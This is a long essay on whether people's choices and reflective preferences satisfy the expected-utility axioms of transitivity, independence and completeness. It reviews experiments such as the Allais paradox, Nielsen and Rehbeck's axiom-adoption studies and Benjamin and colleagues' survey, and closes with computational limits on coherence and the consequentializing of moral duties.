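
Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that the triangle inequality is too easy to satisfy. In 100 rounds of choices among A, B and C, a person could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A in 66 rounds, and have the opposite preferences in the other 34. Her preferences are never transitive, but she passes the test because 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which is below the limit of 1. Because overall frequencies can hide such cycles, Birnbaum recommends recording which choices occur together in the same round.

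He also objects that the statistical test treats repeated choices as independent. For 15 of the 18 students, choices in nearby rounds were more alike than choices in rounds far apart, as one would expect if their preferences drifted. Birnbaum prefers a model in which a person has fixed preferences within each round and sometimes makes an error. If she answers the same question twice in a round and the probability of an error is e, her answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), because they differ only when she makes exactly one error. Someone who changes her answer 18% of the time therefore has an error rate of 10%.

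These are objections to the method, and Birnbaum largely accepts the conclusion. In an earlier study with a colleague, his model implied that only about 1% of participants were truly intransitive over a set of three gambles. He does point to one of the 18 students, whose choices formed a four-gamble cycle in 12 of 20 rounds. He can't tell whether the pattern is real, because with so many possible cycles, one may turn up by chance.

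The strongest evidence for true cycles uses the time people take to choose. People choose more slowly, and make more errors, when they are close to indifferent. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, prove that this makes it possible to separate preferences from noise. Suppose someone chooses between x and y many times. Let p(x) be the share of choices that go to x, and let Fₓ(t) be the share of those choices that she makes within t seconds. She prefers x if

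p(x)·Fₓ(t) ≥ p(y)·F_y(t) for every t, with a strict inequality for some t.

By every deadline, x must have been chosen at least as often as y. The result holds for any noise that averages to zero, as long as stronger preferences lead to faster choices.

One subject chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. But the same subject chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60%. (A hundred of these dollars were worth one euro.) All three comparisons passed the response-time test, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count this as a true cycle. Another subject's majority choices also formed a cycle, but one comparison failed the test, so the researchers drew no conclusion.

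They applied the method to two existing data sets, with 60 and 30 subjects. In one, it could settle every comparison in about 21% of the possible cycles, and the average subject's preferences were truly cyclic in 19% of those. In the other, it could settle every comparison in about 54%, and the average subject's preferences were truly cyclic in 14% of those.

These percentages are shares of possible cycles, not of people or choices, and a single comparison can belong to many cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues show that reversing one comparison in a ranking of 102 objects can create as few as one cycle of three or as many as 100. The theorem also concerns a person's true frequencies and response times, but the researchers had to estimate these from 20 choices per pair in the smaller data set. Someone with no preference between two gambles would have about a one-in-four chance of choosing the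 first at least 12 times out of 20. The evidence makes it likely that some people have cyclic preferences over gambles like Tversky's, but it is less informative about how far their preferences are from transitive.

### Independence

The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous counterexample to independence in 1953. In a common version with dollar prizes, someone chooses between options A and B, and then between options C and D. A draw from 100 numbered tickets decides what she wins.

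| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and then D, because a 10% chance of winning seems hardly worse than an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both choices. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so set u(nothing) = 0. Choosing A over B then requires

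u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m), which simplifies to 0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m).

Choosing D over C requires

0.10·u($5m) > 0.11·u($1m),

which is the exact opposite. It makes no difference how cautious the person is or how little she would value the extra $4 million. The table shows how her choices violate independence. A and B give the same prize on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. Without that column, the two choices are identical.

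Economists call this pattern the common-consequence effect. Omar's choices show the related common-ratio effect, in which his preference reverses when the chances of winning in both options fall by half. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported both effects in *Prospect Theory* (1979), using hypothetical prizes. In their version of Allais's problem, 82% of 72 people preferred a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400.

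Noise complicates these results too. Suppose someone satisfies independence and mildly prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but her choices are noisy, so she takes the certain money only 80% of the time. Dividing both chances by four gives a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, and also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If the noise is normally distributed and stays the same size, she will now choose the $3,000 option only about 58% of the time. If she faces each choice once, she will switch in Omar's direction about 33% of the time and in the opposite direction about 12%. A researcher could mistake this difference for a common-ratio effect in her preferences.

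*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this problem by asking people for valuations instead of choices, because errors in valuations should cancel out on average, whatever the size of the stakes. Its online experiment with 900 participants found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference, although the same participants showed the usual effect when they made choices. This result is an average, so some participants may still have violated independence in opposite directions.

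In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Using new experimental data and a method that separates noise from preferences under weaker assumptions, they found that both effects reflect systematic preferences that noise can't explain. The dispute about the common-ratio effect is still open and depends largely on what each side assumes about errors.

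Allais's own pattern also depends heavily on the prizes and probabilities used. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies. They found the pattern mainly when the prizes were large and hypothetical and the middle prize was close to the top one. With some other probabilities, people tended to violate independence in the opposite direction.

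A test without certain prizes or large sums comes from Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*. They asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to make the same 15 decisions five times, without any feedback. One decision was between these two lotteries, which have the same average of £12 (or €12 in Germany):

- a 25% chance of nothing, a 30% chance of £10 and a 45% chance of £20
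- a 25% chance of nothing, a 40% chance of £9 and a 35% chance of £24

Another decision offered the same lotteries with every chance of winning halved. In the first round, 32% of subjects violated independence across the two decisions, and 25% did in the last, a fall that could be due to chance. Someone who tossed a coin for each decision would violate it half the time. Not every violation was a reversal, because subjects could postpone a decision, and choosing from the original pair but postponing the halved pair also counted. They postponed the halved pair, which had awkward probabilities such as 62.5%, in about one trial in eight.

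### Completeness

Most experiments can't detect gaps in people's preferences, because they require an answer to every question. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 online participants to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 if it was and $9 if it wasn't. Participants could rank either gamble higher or rank the two equally, but they could also answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2".

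Participants who would rather not think have a reason to say every time that they can't rank the gambles, so Nielsen and Rigotti had to give them a reason to answer honestly. They told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their rankings, ignoring any question they couldn't answer, and then use those tastes to choose a gamble for them. A participant who ranked gambles at random would therefore risk getting one she didn't want.

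About 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Uncertainty about the dictionary explains little of this, since 37% still said they didn't know at least once when Nielsen and Rigotti stated the probability. Participants tended to say they didn't know when the gambles had very different payoffs, and usually reported indifference when the gambles were similar. Iris's trouble with a jewelled egg and a wedding album fits this pattern.

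Participants also answered the same questions without the option to say they were indifferent or didn't know. In 14% of the cases where they had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps that people aren't aware of. If so, 98% of participants have incomplete preferences. They point out that reversals were most common on the questions that other participants most often said they couldn't answer, with correlations of about 0.8. But ordinary errors would probably be most common on the same questions, because hard questions produce both mistakes and doubts. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't rule out random variation in choice. The 39% figure is therefore much better evidence of gaps than the 98% figure.

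Other experiments have charged people for postponing a choice. Nielsen and Rigotti describe one in which Costa-Gomes and co-authors offered people a choice of headsets. Subjects could put off the decision until the end of the session at a small cost, and 35% did so at least once. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, postponing gave subjects no new information and cost them 50 pence or cents if that decision was drawn for payment. In each of the five rounds, about 15% of subjects postponed at least one decision, while the share who violated transitivity fell from 25% to 12%. Practice apparently made people's choices more consistent without making their preferences more complete. However, 20 subjects postponed the pair with awkward probabilities every time, and some of them may have wanted to avoid the arithmetic.

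Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty*, looked for gaps in preferences that come from unsettled beliefs. Someone may have a range of probabilities for an event and prefer one bet to another only if it is better for every probability in the range. Such a range is like Iris's two utility functions, but for beliefs. Cettolin and Riedl designed choices in which such a person would behave differently from anyone with complete preferences. About half of their subjects behaved like someone with incomplete preferences, and the researchers argue that neither mistakes nor a distorted sense of probability explains the pattern.

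Estimates of how many people are indecisive vary widely with the method. Nielsen and Rigotti report that about 10% of subjects showed indecision in experiments from the 1980s, while 87% said at least once that they were unsure in a 2015 experiment. The share also rises when the options are harder to understand. When Nielsen and Rigotti wrote payoffs as long algebraic expressions with unknown terms, about half of participants said they couldn't rank them.

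Gaps in people's preferences also affect the evidence on transitivity. When participants had to choose, 4.0% of their choices violated transitivity, compared with 3.3% when they could report indifference or ignorance. The 3.3% falls to 1.7% if only strict preferences are counted. So some of the cycles found in forced choices may come from people who have no preference but must pick something.

### How far from consistent?

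A yes-or-no test of consistency treats someone who makes one slip in 50 choices the same as someone who chooses at random, so researchers also measure how far a person is from consistency. Dohmen and Gerasimou, for example, count the fewest decisions they would have to ignore or change to make a subject's choices consistent. Their subjects averaged 1.45 such decisions out of 15 in the first round and 0.86 in the last.

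The usual measure for choices from a budget is an efficiency index devised by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a participant has 60 tokens to spend on two payouts, one she will receive if a coin lands heads and one she will receive if it lands tails. The prices change between rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $1 on heads / on tails | 1 / 2 tokens | 2 / 1 tokens |
| What she buys | P: $16 on heads, $22 on tails | Q: $24 on heads, $12 on tails |
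| Cost of what she buys | 60 tokens | 60 tokens |
| Cost of the other bundle | Q would cost 48 | P would cost 54 |

In round 1 she could have bought Q and had 12 tokens left over, so she seems to prefer P. In round 2 she could have bought P and had 6 left over, so she seems to prefer Q. If she always likes having more money, no utility function fits both choices.

We calculate the index by shrinking both budgets by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears. With fewer than 54 tokens in round 2, she couldn't have afforded P, so buying Q would no longer suggest that she prefers it to P. Her index is therefore 54/60 = 0.9, and we can read this as wasting up to 10% of her budget. Consistent choices score 1. The grocery shopper who bought baskets X and Y for £20 each scores 19.50/20 = 0.975.

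In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 25 decisions of this kind to 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. The average score was 0.88. Men, younger people, and people with more education or higher incomes scored higher on average. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as income and education. This is some evidence that inconsistency costs people money, but the same skills could make people both more consistent in experiments and better at managing money.

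A high score doesn't establish that someone maximizes expected utility. The index tests only whether some utility function over bundles fits the choices, and that function need not weight outcomes by their probabilities. Someone who always spent every token on heads would score a perfect 1, even though she could have had the same chance of a bigger prize by betting on tails whenever heads cost more. The index also can't detect gaps in participants' preferences, because they have to buy something in every round.

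### Preferences that change with the date

Even if a person satisfies every axiom today and every axiom next month, her preferences on the two dates may conflict. The most familiar example is present bias, an extra preference for whatever is available now. In a common model, a person values a reward of x at x if it comes today and at βx if it comes later, where β is less than 1. (The full model also discounts later rewards gradually, which makes little difference over a day.) Let β be 0.8, and suppose that Nora can have £100 in 30 days or £110 in 31 days:

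| | £100 on day 30 | £110 on day 31 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to her today | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.8 × 110 = 88 | £110 |
| Value to her on day 30 | 100 | 0.8 × 110 = 88 | £100 |

Nora's preferences on each date are complete and transitive. If she ranks lotteries over dated payments by their average value, she also satisfies independence and continuity on both dates. But if we pool the two sets of preferences, she strictly prefers each payment to the other, so the two sets don't form a single preference relation. The theorem gives her one utility function for today and another for day 30, but it doesn't determine which one represents what she values.

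If Nora says today that she would take £100 now over £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30, she hasn't contradicted herself, because those are four different outcomes. An experimenter can detect a conflict only by asking her about the same payments again on day 30, when she might switch to the £100. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) tested for such reversals with work as well as money. Participants divided tedious tasks between two future dates and then divided them again when the earlier date arrived. They showed considerable present bias about work, tending to put off tasks that had become due that day, but very little about money. One likely reason is that people can save or borrow money, so when they are paid need not determine when they spend.

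### Who comes close, and over which options?

Dohmen and Gerasimou tested several axioms on the same people, so their data show how many satisfy them together. Over all 75 decisions, 26% of subjects chose as if they had a single complete and transitive ranking of the seven lotteries, and 17% were also consistent with expected utility. These figures count a subject who switches between two lotteries as indifferent between them. Within a single round, where switching can't arise, the share consistent with expected utility rose from 24% in the first round to 40% in the last. Subjects who scored higher on a reasoning test were more consistent.

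So an exact utility function describes a minority of people, even for a few small money prizes. Of the axioms, transitivity is the best approximation. About half of the subjects in the combined data violated it somewhere, but nobody had a cycle of strict preferences like Nora's. Their violations involved indifference or a postponed choice, which the simplest money pumps can't exploit. Independence is a poorer approximation, especially when one option is a large and certain gain. Few comparisons between simple gambles violate completeness, but a substantial minority of people violate it in at least one, and violations become more common as the options become more complicated or less alike.

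Even where the axioms approximate people's choices well, it would be risky to assume that they do so for the rest of what people value. These experiments offered money, headsets and tedious tasks, so researchers could provide whatever the subject chose. They can't do that for a lottery between careers, or between keeping a promise and helping a friend, so they can only ask people what they would choose. These choices also involve comparing very different things, and Nielsen and Rigotti's results suggest that gaps are most likely in such comparisons.

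## Would people's preferences become coherent if they reflected?

Most participants in choice experiments never learn that their choices violate an axiom. A defender of the axioms can therefore accept that people's actual choices are inconsistent and make the weaker claim that their considered preferences, the ones they would have after careful thought, would satisfy the axioms. Savage was an early example. When Allais gave him a version of the Allais problem in Paris in 1952, Savage chose A and then D, which violated his own theory. He later rewrote the options as numbered tickets, decided that tickets 12–100 shouldn't matter, and switched from D to C. He concluded that he had "corrected an error".

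*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) links this defence to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. Savage kept the principle of independence and gave up his judgment, but someone else might keep D and give up independence.

Whether the theorem can serve as a standard for people depends heavily on whether they would accept its axioms on reflection. If Omar would agree on reflection that his reversal was a slip, then a pension adviser who corrects it is helping him by his own standards. If he understands the axiom and still wants to violate it, the adviser needs another argument, such as a money pump, and Omar may reject its assumptions too. His agreement wouldn't prove that rationality requires the axioms, since people can agree to bad principles,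 but without it the adviser is imposing a standard that Omar doesn't share. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) credits the theorist Itzhak Gilboa with proposing a test in 2010, which is to show people the axiom and their own choices and see whether they change their minds.

### Do people correct their violations?

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had already tried something similar in 1974. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, showed each person an argument for the pattern of choices they hadn't made, and asked them to choose again. Violations of independence were still the most common pattern. But the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

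Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used real money and asked people whether they wanted to follow the axioms. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw a series of rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to have it determine a choice for them or to make that choice themselves. If a participant adopted transitivity, for example, and chose A over B and B over C, her choice between A and C would automatically be A. Next, participants chose between lotteries that had produced violations in earlier studies. Finally, they saw each of their violations next to the rule they had adopted, and could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

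The main rules included transitivity, independence and stochastic dominance. There were three others:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks fish from a menu of fish, chicken and soup to pick fish again when the soup has run out.
- Branch independence says that if two lotteries share a prize with the same probability, replacing that prize in both of them shouldn't change which one you prefer. Allais's pattern violates this rule.
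- Consistency requires the same choice whenever the same pair comes up.

Between 82% and 90% of participants adopted each rule. They still violated the rules they had adopted in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for the rules they had declined. When they saw the 468 conflicts between their lottery choices and the rules they had adopted, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47%, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes, but they warn against generalizing from one experiment.

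People might adopt any rule an experimenter shows them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included "control axioms", each the opposite of one of the main rules. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Participants adopted these rules only about 11% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything. But when they had adopted an opposite rule and then violated it, they changed their lottery choices to fit it in 20% of cases. Some of the 47% therefore probably reflects a general tendency to follow whatever rule is on the screen.

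The size of this problem varies from rule to rule, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's data show:

| Rule | Conflicts in which people changed their lotteries to fit the rule | The same for its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Branch independence | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
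| Independence | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Stochastic dominance | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data. They object that the original tests treated several violations by one person as independent, and gave more weight to rules with more questions. After correcting for both problems, they still found that people were more likely overall to change their choices to fit a main rule than to fit its opposite. But when they tested each rule separately, they found a reliable difference only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The comparison for consistency is almost useless because it rests on seven conflicts with the opposite rule.

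The result for independence is less likely to be due to a small sample, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested that axiom online with 500 people. These participants changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31%. Those who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to change their lottery choices (36%) than to drop independence (17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. If reflection favoured independence, we would expect the higher scorers to favour it more.

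Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. So they did tend to revise their choices toward the rule, but they left most violations uncorrected. About half the participants also adopted the opposite rule, under which a diner should switch from fish to chicken because the soup has run out, so many of them may not have been thinking very hard.

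Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why people rarely correct violations of independence. People may reject the axiom, or they may find rules about mixtures of lotteries so hard to follow that they don't recognize their violations even when they see them on the screen. If the second explanation is right, people might correct their violations with better help.

Benjamin and colleagues tried to provide that help by breaking independence into six smaller axioms, each simple enough to need no explanation. They tested the axioms on 596 Cornell students, using hypothetical choices about retirement investments. They showed students pairs of their own choices that should match under one of the axioms, and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students made 46% of inconsistent pairs consistent but changed only 1.9% of consistent pairs, so being asked was rarely enough to make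 them change a choice.

Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%. (Choosing at random would give 50%.) Intransitivities fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. This is the best evidence for the fallback claim, although no money was at stake.

One of the six smaller axioms was an exception, with violations starting at 13.9% and ending at 14.2%. In one version of the survey, students planned what to do if an investment had gone badly by age 50. They could take $72,000 a year in retirement, or an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. The axiom requires the same choice whether or not the student reached that point by turning down a certain $100,000. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that violations may have persisted because of regret or a comparison with the rejected $100,000.

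### Violations that people have reasons for

The economists Humphrey and Kruse, whose work Bayle and colleagues cite in support of their results, repeated Slovic and Tversky's test in 2024 with 147 participants and real money. At first, 60 participants violated independence, with Allais's pattern and the reverse pattern about equally common. Those 60 then read an argument for satisfying independence, while the other 87 read an argument for Allais's pattern. Afterwards, 61 participants violated independence, 50 of them in Allais's pattern.

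Each argument persuaded some of its readers. Of the 60 people who had violated independence, 32 switched to satisfying it, while 31 of the other 87 switched to Allais's pattern. Some of this may be ordinary wavering, but that alone wouldn't explain why Allais's pattern became more common and the reverse pattern, for which nobody offered an argument, became less common. Most people who had shown the reverse pattern gave it up.

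Herweg and colleagues looked for other violations that people might have reasons for. One of their problems was a choice between these two lotteries:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
| L₁ | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| L₂ | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. L₁ also offers a 42% chance of €9, while L₂ offers only a 38% chance, so stochastic dominance requires choosing L₁. But someone who chooses L₁ and ends up in state 4 gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30.

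Suppose that regret grows with the square of the amount missed. The expected regret from each choice is then

L₁: 0.18 × 9² + 0.20 × 30² ≈ 195

L₂: 0.20 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² ≈ 122,

so a person who cares enough about regret will choose L₂. If regret grew only in proportion to the amount missed, L₁ would cause slightly less of it, 7.62 against 7.98. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose L₂.

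Whether this is a violation depends on how we describe the outcomes, as with Maurice's decision to go mountaineering. If "€0, having missed €30" is a different outcome from "€0", L₁ no longer dominates L₂. Herweg and colleagues count only the money and ask whether people stand by their choice.

Their main experiment had 237 participants, mostly students in Bonn. It tested stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a consistency rule that requires people to treat lotteries alike if they give each prize the same probability. They called each rule a "choice assistant". They left out the opposite rules because they suspected that absurd alternatives made the main rules look better. In the final stage, participants reviewed all their choices relating to a rule together, even if they had not adopted the rule or had never violated it.

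They counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up adopting the rule and correcting her choices, and as intentional if she declined the rule and still violated it. With four rules per participant, there were 948 cases to classify. Of these, 59% showed no violation and 16% were hard to interpret. About 70% of the remaining 25% were intentional. The intentional share was 45% for stochastic dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency and 91% for branch independence.

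### Why the experiments disagree

Nielsen and Rehbeck found far more corrections than rejections, and Herweg and colleagues found the opposite. Much of the difference comes from whom they counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had adopted a rule and then violated it, so people who rejected the rule from the start could not count as intentional violators. When Herweg and colleagues excluded such people from their data, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, to 13% for stochastic dominance, 43% for transitivity, 45% for consistency and 63% for branch independence.

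Herweg and colleagues' own method has the reverse problem. A participant might decline a choice assistant because she likes making her own choices, as people generally do, and then leave her answers unchanged because she is tired. She would count as violating the rule on purpose. In about 70% of the cases they class as intentional, the participant had declined the rule from the start. Some of these people surely did reject the axiom, but we can't tell from the experiment how many.

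How the options are displayed also matters, at least for stochastic dominance. The main experiment showed both lotteries' prizes for each state, which makes missing out on €30 easy to notice. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 participants the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, and nobody violated dominance. But for the other three rules, between 71% and 87% of clear violations were still intentional, so the display doesn't explain those results.

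Finally, the experiments gave people different things to reflect on. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them a general rule, Benjamin and colleagues showed them two choices that differed in one small way, and Humphrey and Kruse gave them an argument for the opposite behaviour. People seem most willing to become consistent when an inconsistency is easy to see and they have no particular reason for it. Many violations of transitivity are like this, although Herweg and colleagues built theirs around regret. People often have a reason for violating independence, such as wanting to be sure of getting a million dollars.

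None of these experiments tested whether reflection makes preferences complete. But Benjamin and colleagues let students who had chosen intransitively among a set of options refuse to rank them. When students refused, 46% said they didn't know which option they preferred, and only 15% said the options were equally good. For these students, reflection may have revealed a preferential gap but not resolved it.

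### More than one way to become consistent

Even if Nora wants to get rid of her cycle, the axioms don't tell her how. She can restore transitivity by reversing any one of her three preferences:

| Preference she reverses | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Home over the sea | sea ≻ mountains ≻ home |
| The sea over the mountains | mountains ≻ home ≻ sea |
| The mountains over home | home ≻ sea ≻ mountains |

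Each repair keeps two of her three preferences, and each puts a different holiday first.

Katja Grace asks whether an incoherent agent has more reason to become coherent than to become less so. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. She is willing to swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1. An observer may say that she has wasted a dollar, but her preferences also imply that she is just as well off. It is unclear why the lost dollar should be a reason to change her preferences if being just as well off isn't a reason to keep them. Grace notes that people do seem to become more coherent over time, and she asks why.

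People may resolve some conflicts between their preferences by keeping the judgments they trust more. Savage trusted the table of tickets more than his first reaction to Allais's problem, and someone who wants an apple only because she is hungry may trust the price she would usually pay more than the price she would pay today. But this depends on the person's own view of which judgments are reliable, which the four axioms don't cover.

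### Is there a coherent agent underneath?

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden use the term "preference purification" for the approach that treats removing mistakes as a way to uncover preferences a person already had. They argue that it presupposes an inner rational agent whose coherent preferences are distorted by the psychology around it. Suppose a diner takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. She may have made no error of logic or fact, in which case correcting her errors wouldn't tell us which she really prefers. The processes that make her choice depend on the display may be the same ones that give her any preferences about desserts.

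Daniel Hausman defends purified preferences without assuming that they exist in anyone's head. According to Benjamin and colleagues, he regards them as an account of what matters most to a person, which that person can accept or dispute. On this view, the diner's preference is whatever account of her tastes she would accept. Hausman admits that purified preferences are of little use unless we can learn about them from actual behaviour, and Benjamin and colleagues offer their survey as one way to do so.

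When students in Benjamin and colleagues' study changed their choices, 46% said they had made a mistake the first time, as one would expect if they already had a preference and had misreported it. Another 38% said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers count both answers as support for the axioms, but the second suggests that reflection created a new preference.

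A more radical doubt is that human values aren't rankings at all. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (DragonGod, 2023), a forum post mainly about AI systems, describes values as "contextual influences on decision making". Fear, play and friendship, for example, probably evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and have children, but people now value them for their own sake, and each becomes stronger or weaker depending on the situation. A mother might be mostly protective at the playground and mostly ambitious at the office, without any fixed rate at which she trades safety for success.

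This would not by itself violate the axioms, because "a risk taken at the playground" and "a risk taken at the office" can count as different outcomes. It is harder to say what she would prefer on reflection. If her values have no fixed weights, quiet reflection is just another context with its own influences, and someone would have to explain why the preferences she has there should override the others. DragonGod calls the post low-confidence speculation, and it cites no experiments on human choices, but its description fits the diner well.

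### How much coherence can anyone compute?

Reflection also takes time. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) asks what happens to expected-utility theory if choices must be tractable, meaning that the time needed to make them grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description of the available options. Elsewhere, Camara calls it "almost tautological" that real choices must be tractable.

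Suppose someone faces 30 yes-or-no decisions. If the value of each decision doesn't depend on the others, she can make 30 separate comparisons. If every decision affects the value of every other one, she may have to compare all 2³⁰ possible plans, which would take 34 years at one plan per second. A clever method can sometimes avoid checking them all, but Camara proves that for most utility functions no method can do so in general, given widely believed conjectures in computer science such as P ≠ NP.

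Exact maximization is tractable only if the utility function is suitably separable. In the simplest case, total utility is the sum of a separate utility for each decision. An investor who cares about her total income from many assets has this kind of utility function only if she is indifferent to risk, so an investor who dislikes risk can't always find her best portfolio in a reasonable time. Some links between decisions are manageable. For example, where you live affects how much you need sunscreen and a winter coat, but you can work out what you would buy in each place and then choose where to live.

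For many objectives that aren't separable, Camara proves that nobody can have all three of the following:

- choices that are tractable
- choices that satisfy the expected-utility axioms
- a guarantee of getting at least some fixed fraction, however small, of the best possible payoff

A person with too many connected decisions to maximize her own utility function could maximize a simpler one instead. Her choices would look perfectly rational to an observer but might achieve almost nothing of what she wants. By her own standards, she may do better with a rule of thumb that violates the axioms but guarantees, say, half of the best payoff. Careful thought about her own limits could therefore lead her to violate the axioms, contrary to the fallback claim that it would lead people to satisfy them.

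This result concerns worst-case guarantees for problems that can grow without limit. It doesn't excuse Nora's cycle among three holidays, or inconsistent choices in Allais's problem, which is small enough to solve on paper. It applies better to the broader claim that all of a person's values could become a single utility function that guides everything she does.

### Would reflection lead to one utility function?

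A commenter on DragonGod's post defends coherence against the last two doubts, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see that it was a mess of influences and refine them into something like a utility function, because it would then get more of what it wanted. The commenter accepts that full coherence is probably impossible to compute, but thinks this hardly matters in practice, because an agent could fall short of a perfect maximizer and still be far more coherent than we are.

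DragonGod answers that this assumes what it needs to prove, and would refuse a pill that turned its taker into a maximizer of one simple utility function. Refusing makes sense if the person currently has values that the function leaves out. Another reader argues that agents will tend to resolve explicit conflicts among the things they care about most, but won't need or want to become maximizers in everything, because their existing preferences would oppose the changes required. This middle position fits the experiments better than either extreme, since people corrected many conflicts once they saw them but kept others for reasons they still accepted.

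The strongest case for convergence is that preferences constrain one another. Nora's three comparisons leave her with three equally good repairs. But suppose she also prefers the sea to a lake cottage, and the cottage to home. If she gives up her preference for home over the sea, all her other preferences are consistent. If she keeps it, she has to reverse at least two others. The more comparisons she makes, the more likely it is that one repair will require fewer reversals than any other, so thorough reflection might lead her to the same ranking wherever she starts.

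The two sessions that Benjamin and colleagues ran provide a rough test of this. If students were approaching a single set of preferences, their final choices in the two sessions should agree more than their first choices did. Agreement did rise, from 68.1% to 72.2%. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, which could account for some of the remaining disagreement, but among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%. Students' choices became much more consistent within each session but only slightly more consistent between sessions. Each session took only about an hour, so longer reflection might have increased the agreement between sessions.

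## Can goals, duties and incommensurable values be written as one utility function?

A person may have values of very different kinds, however long she reflects. Vera's goal is to help as many people as she can, but she also believes she has duties not to lie or kill. She cares about both her career and spending time with her mother, but has never managed to put them on a common scale. Duties look like the hardest of these values to fit into a utility function, because they seem to limit what a person may do to bring about good outcomes.

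### Turning a duty into a feature of outcomes

Philosophers rewrite duties by a method called consequentializing. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take whatever features of an action are relevant according to a moral theory and build them into the action's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, the rewritten version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. An outcome here is everything that would be true if the person acted, including the act itself. Maurice used the same method when he counted staying at home out of cowardice as a separate outcome.

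Suppose Vera thinks she must not lie, even to stop Tom and Ursula from each telling an equally serious lie. If her utility function subtracts 1 for every lie that anyone tells, it ranks one lie (−1) above two (−2), so she would maximize it by lying to stop them. Douglas Portmore makes the same point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*. In his example, Abe could break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, and two broken promises are worse than one however bad each is.

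If everyone has to share the same ranking of outcomes, a larger penalty for lying won't make it fit each person's duty not to lie. If only Vera lies in one outcome and only Tom lies in another, Vera's duty requires her to choose the second and Tom's requires him to choose the first, so no single ranking fits both duties.

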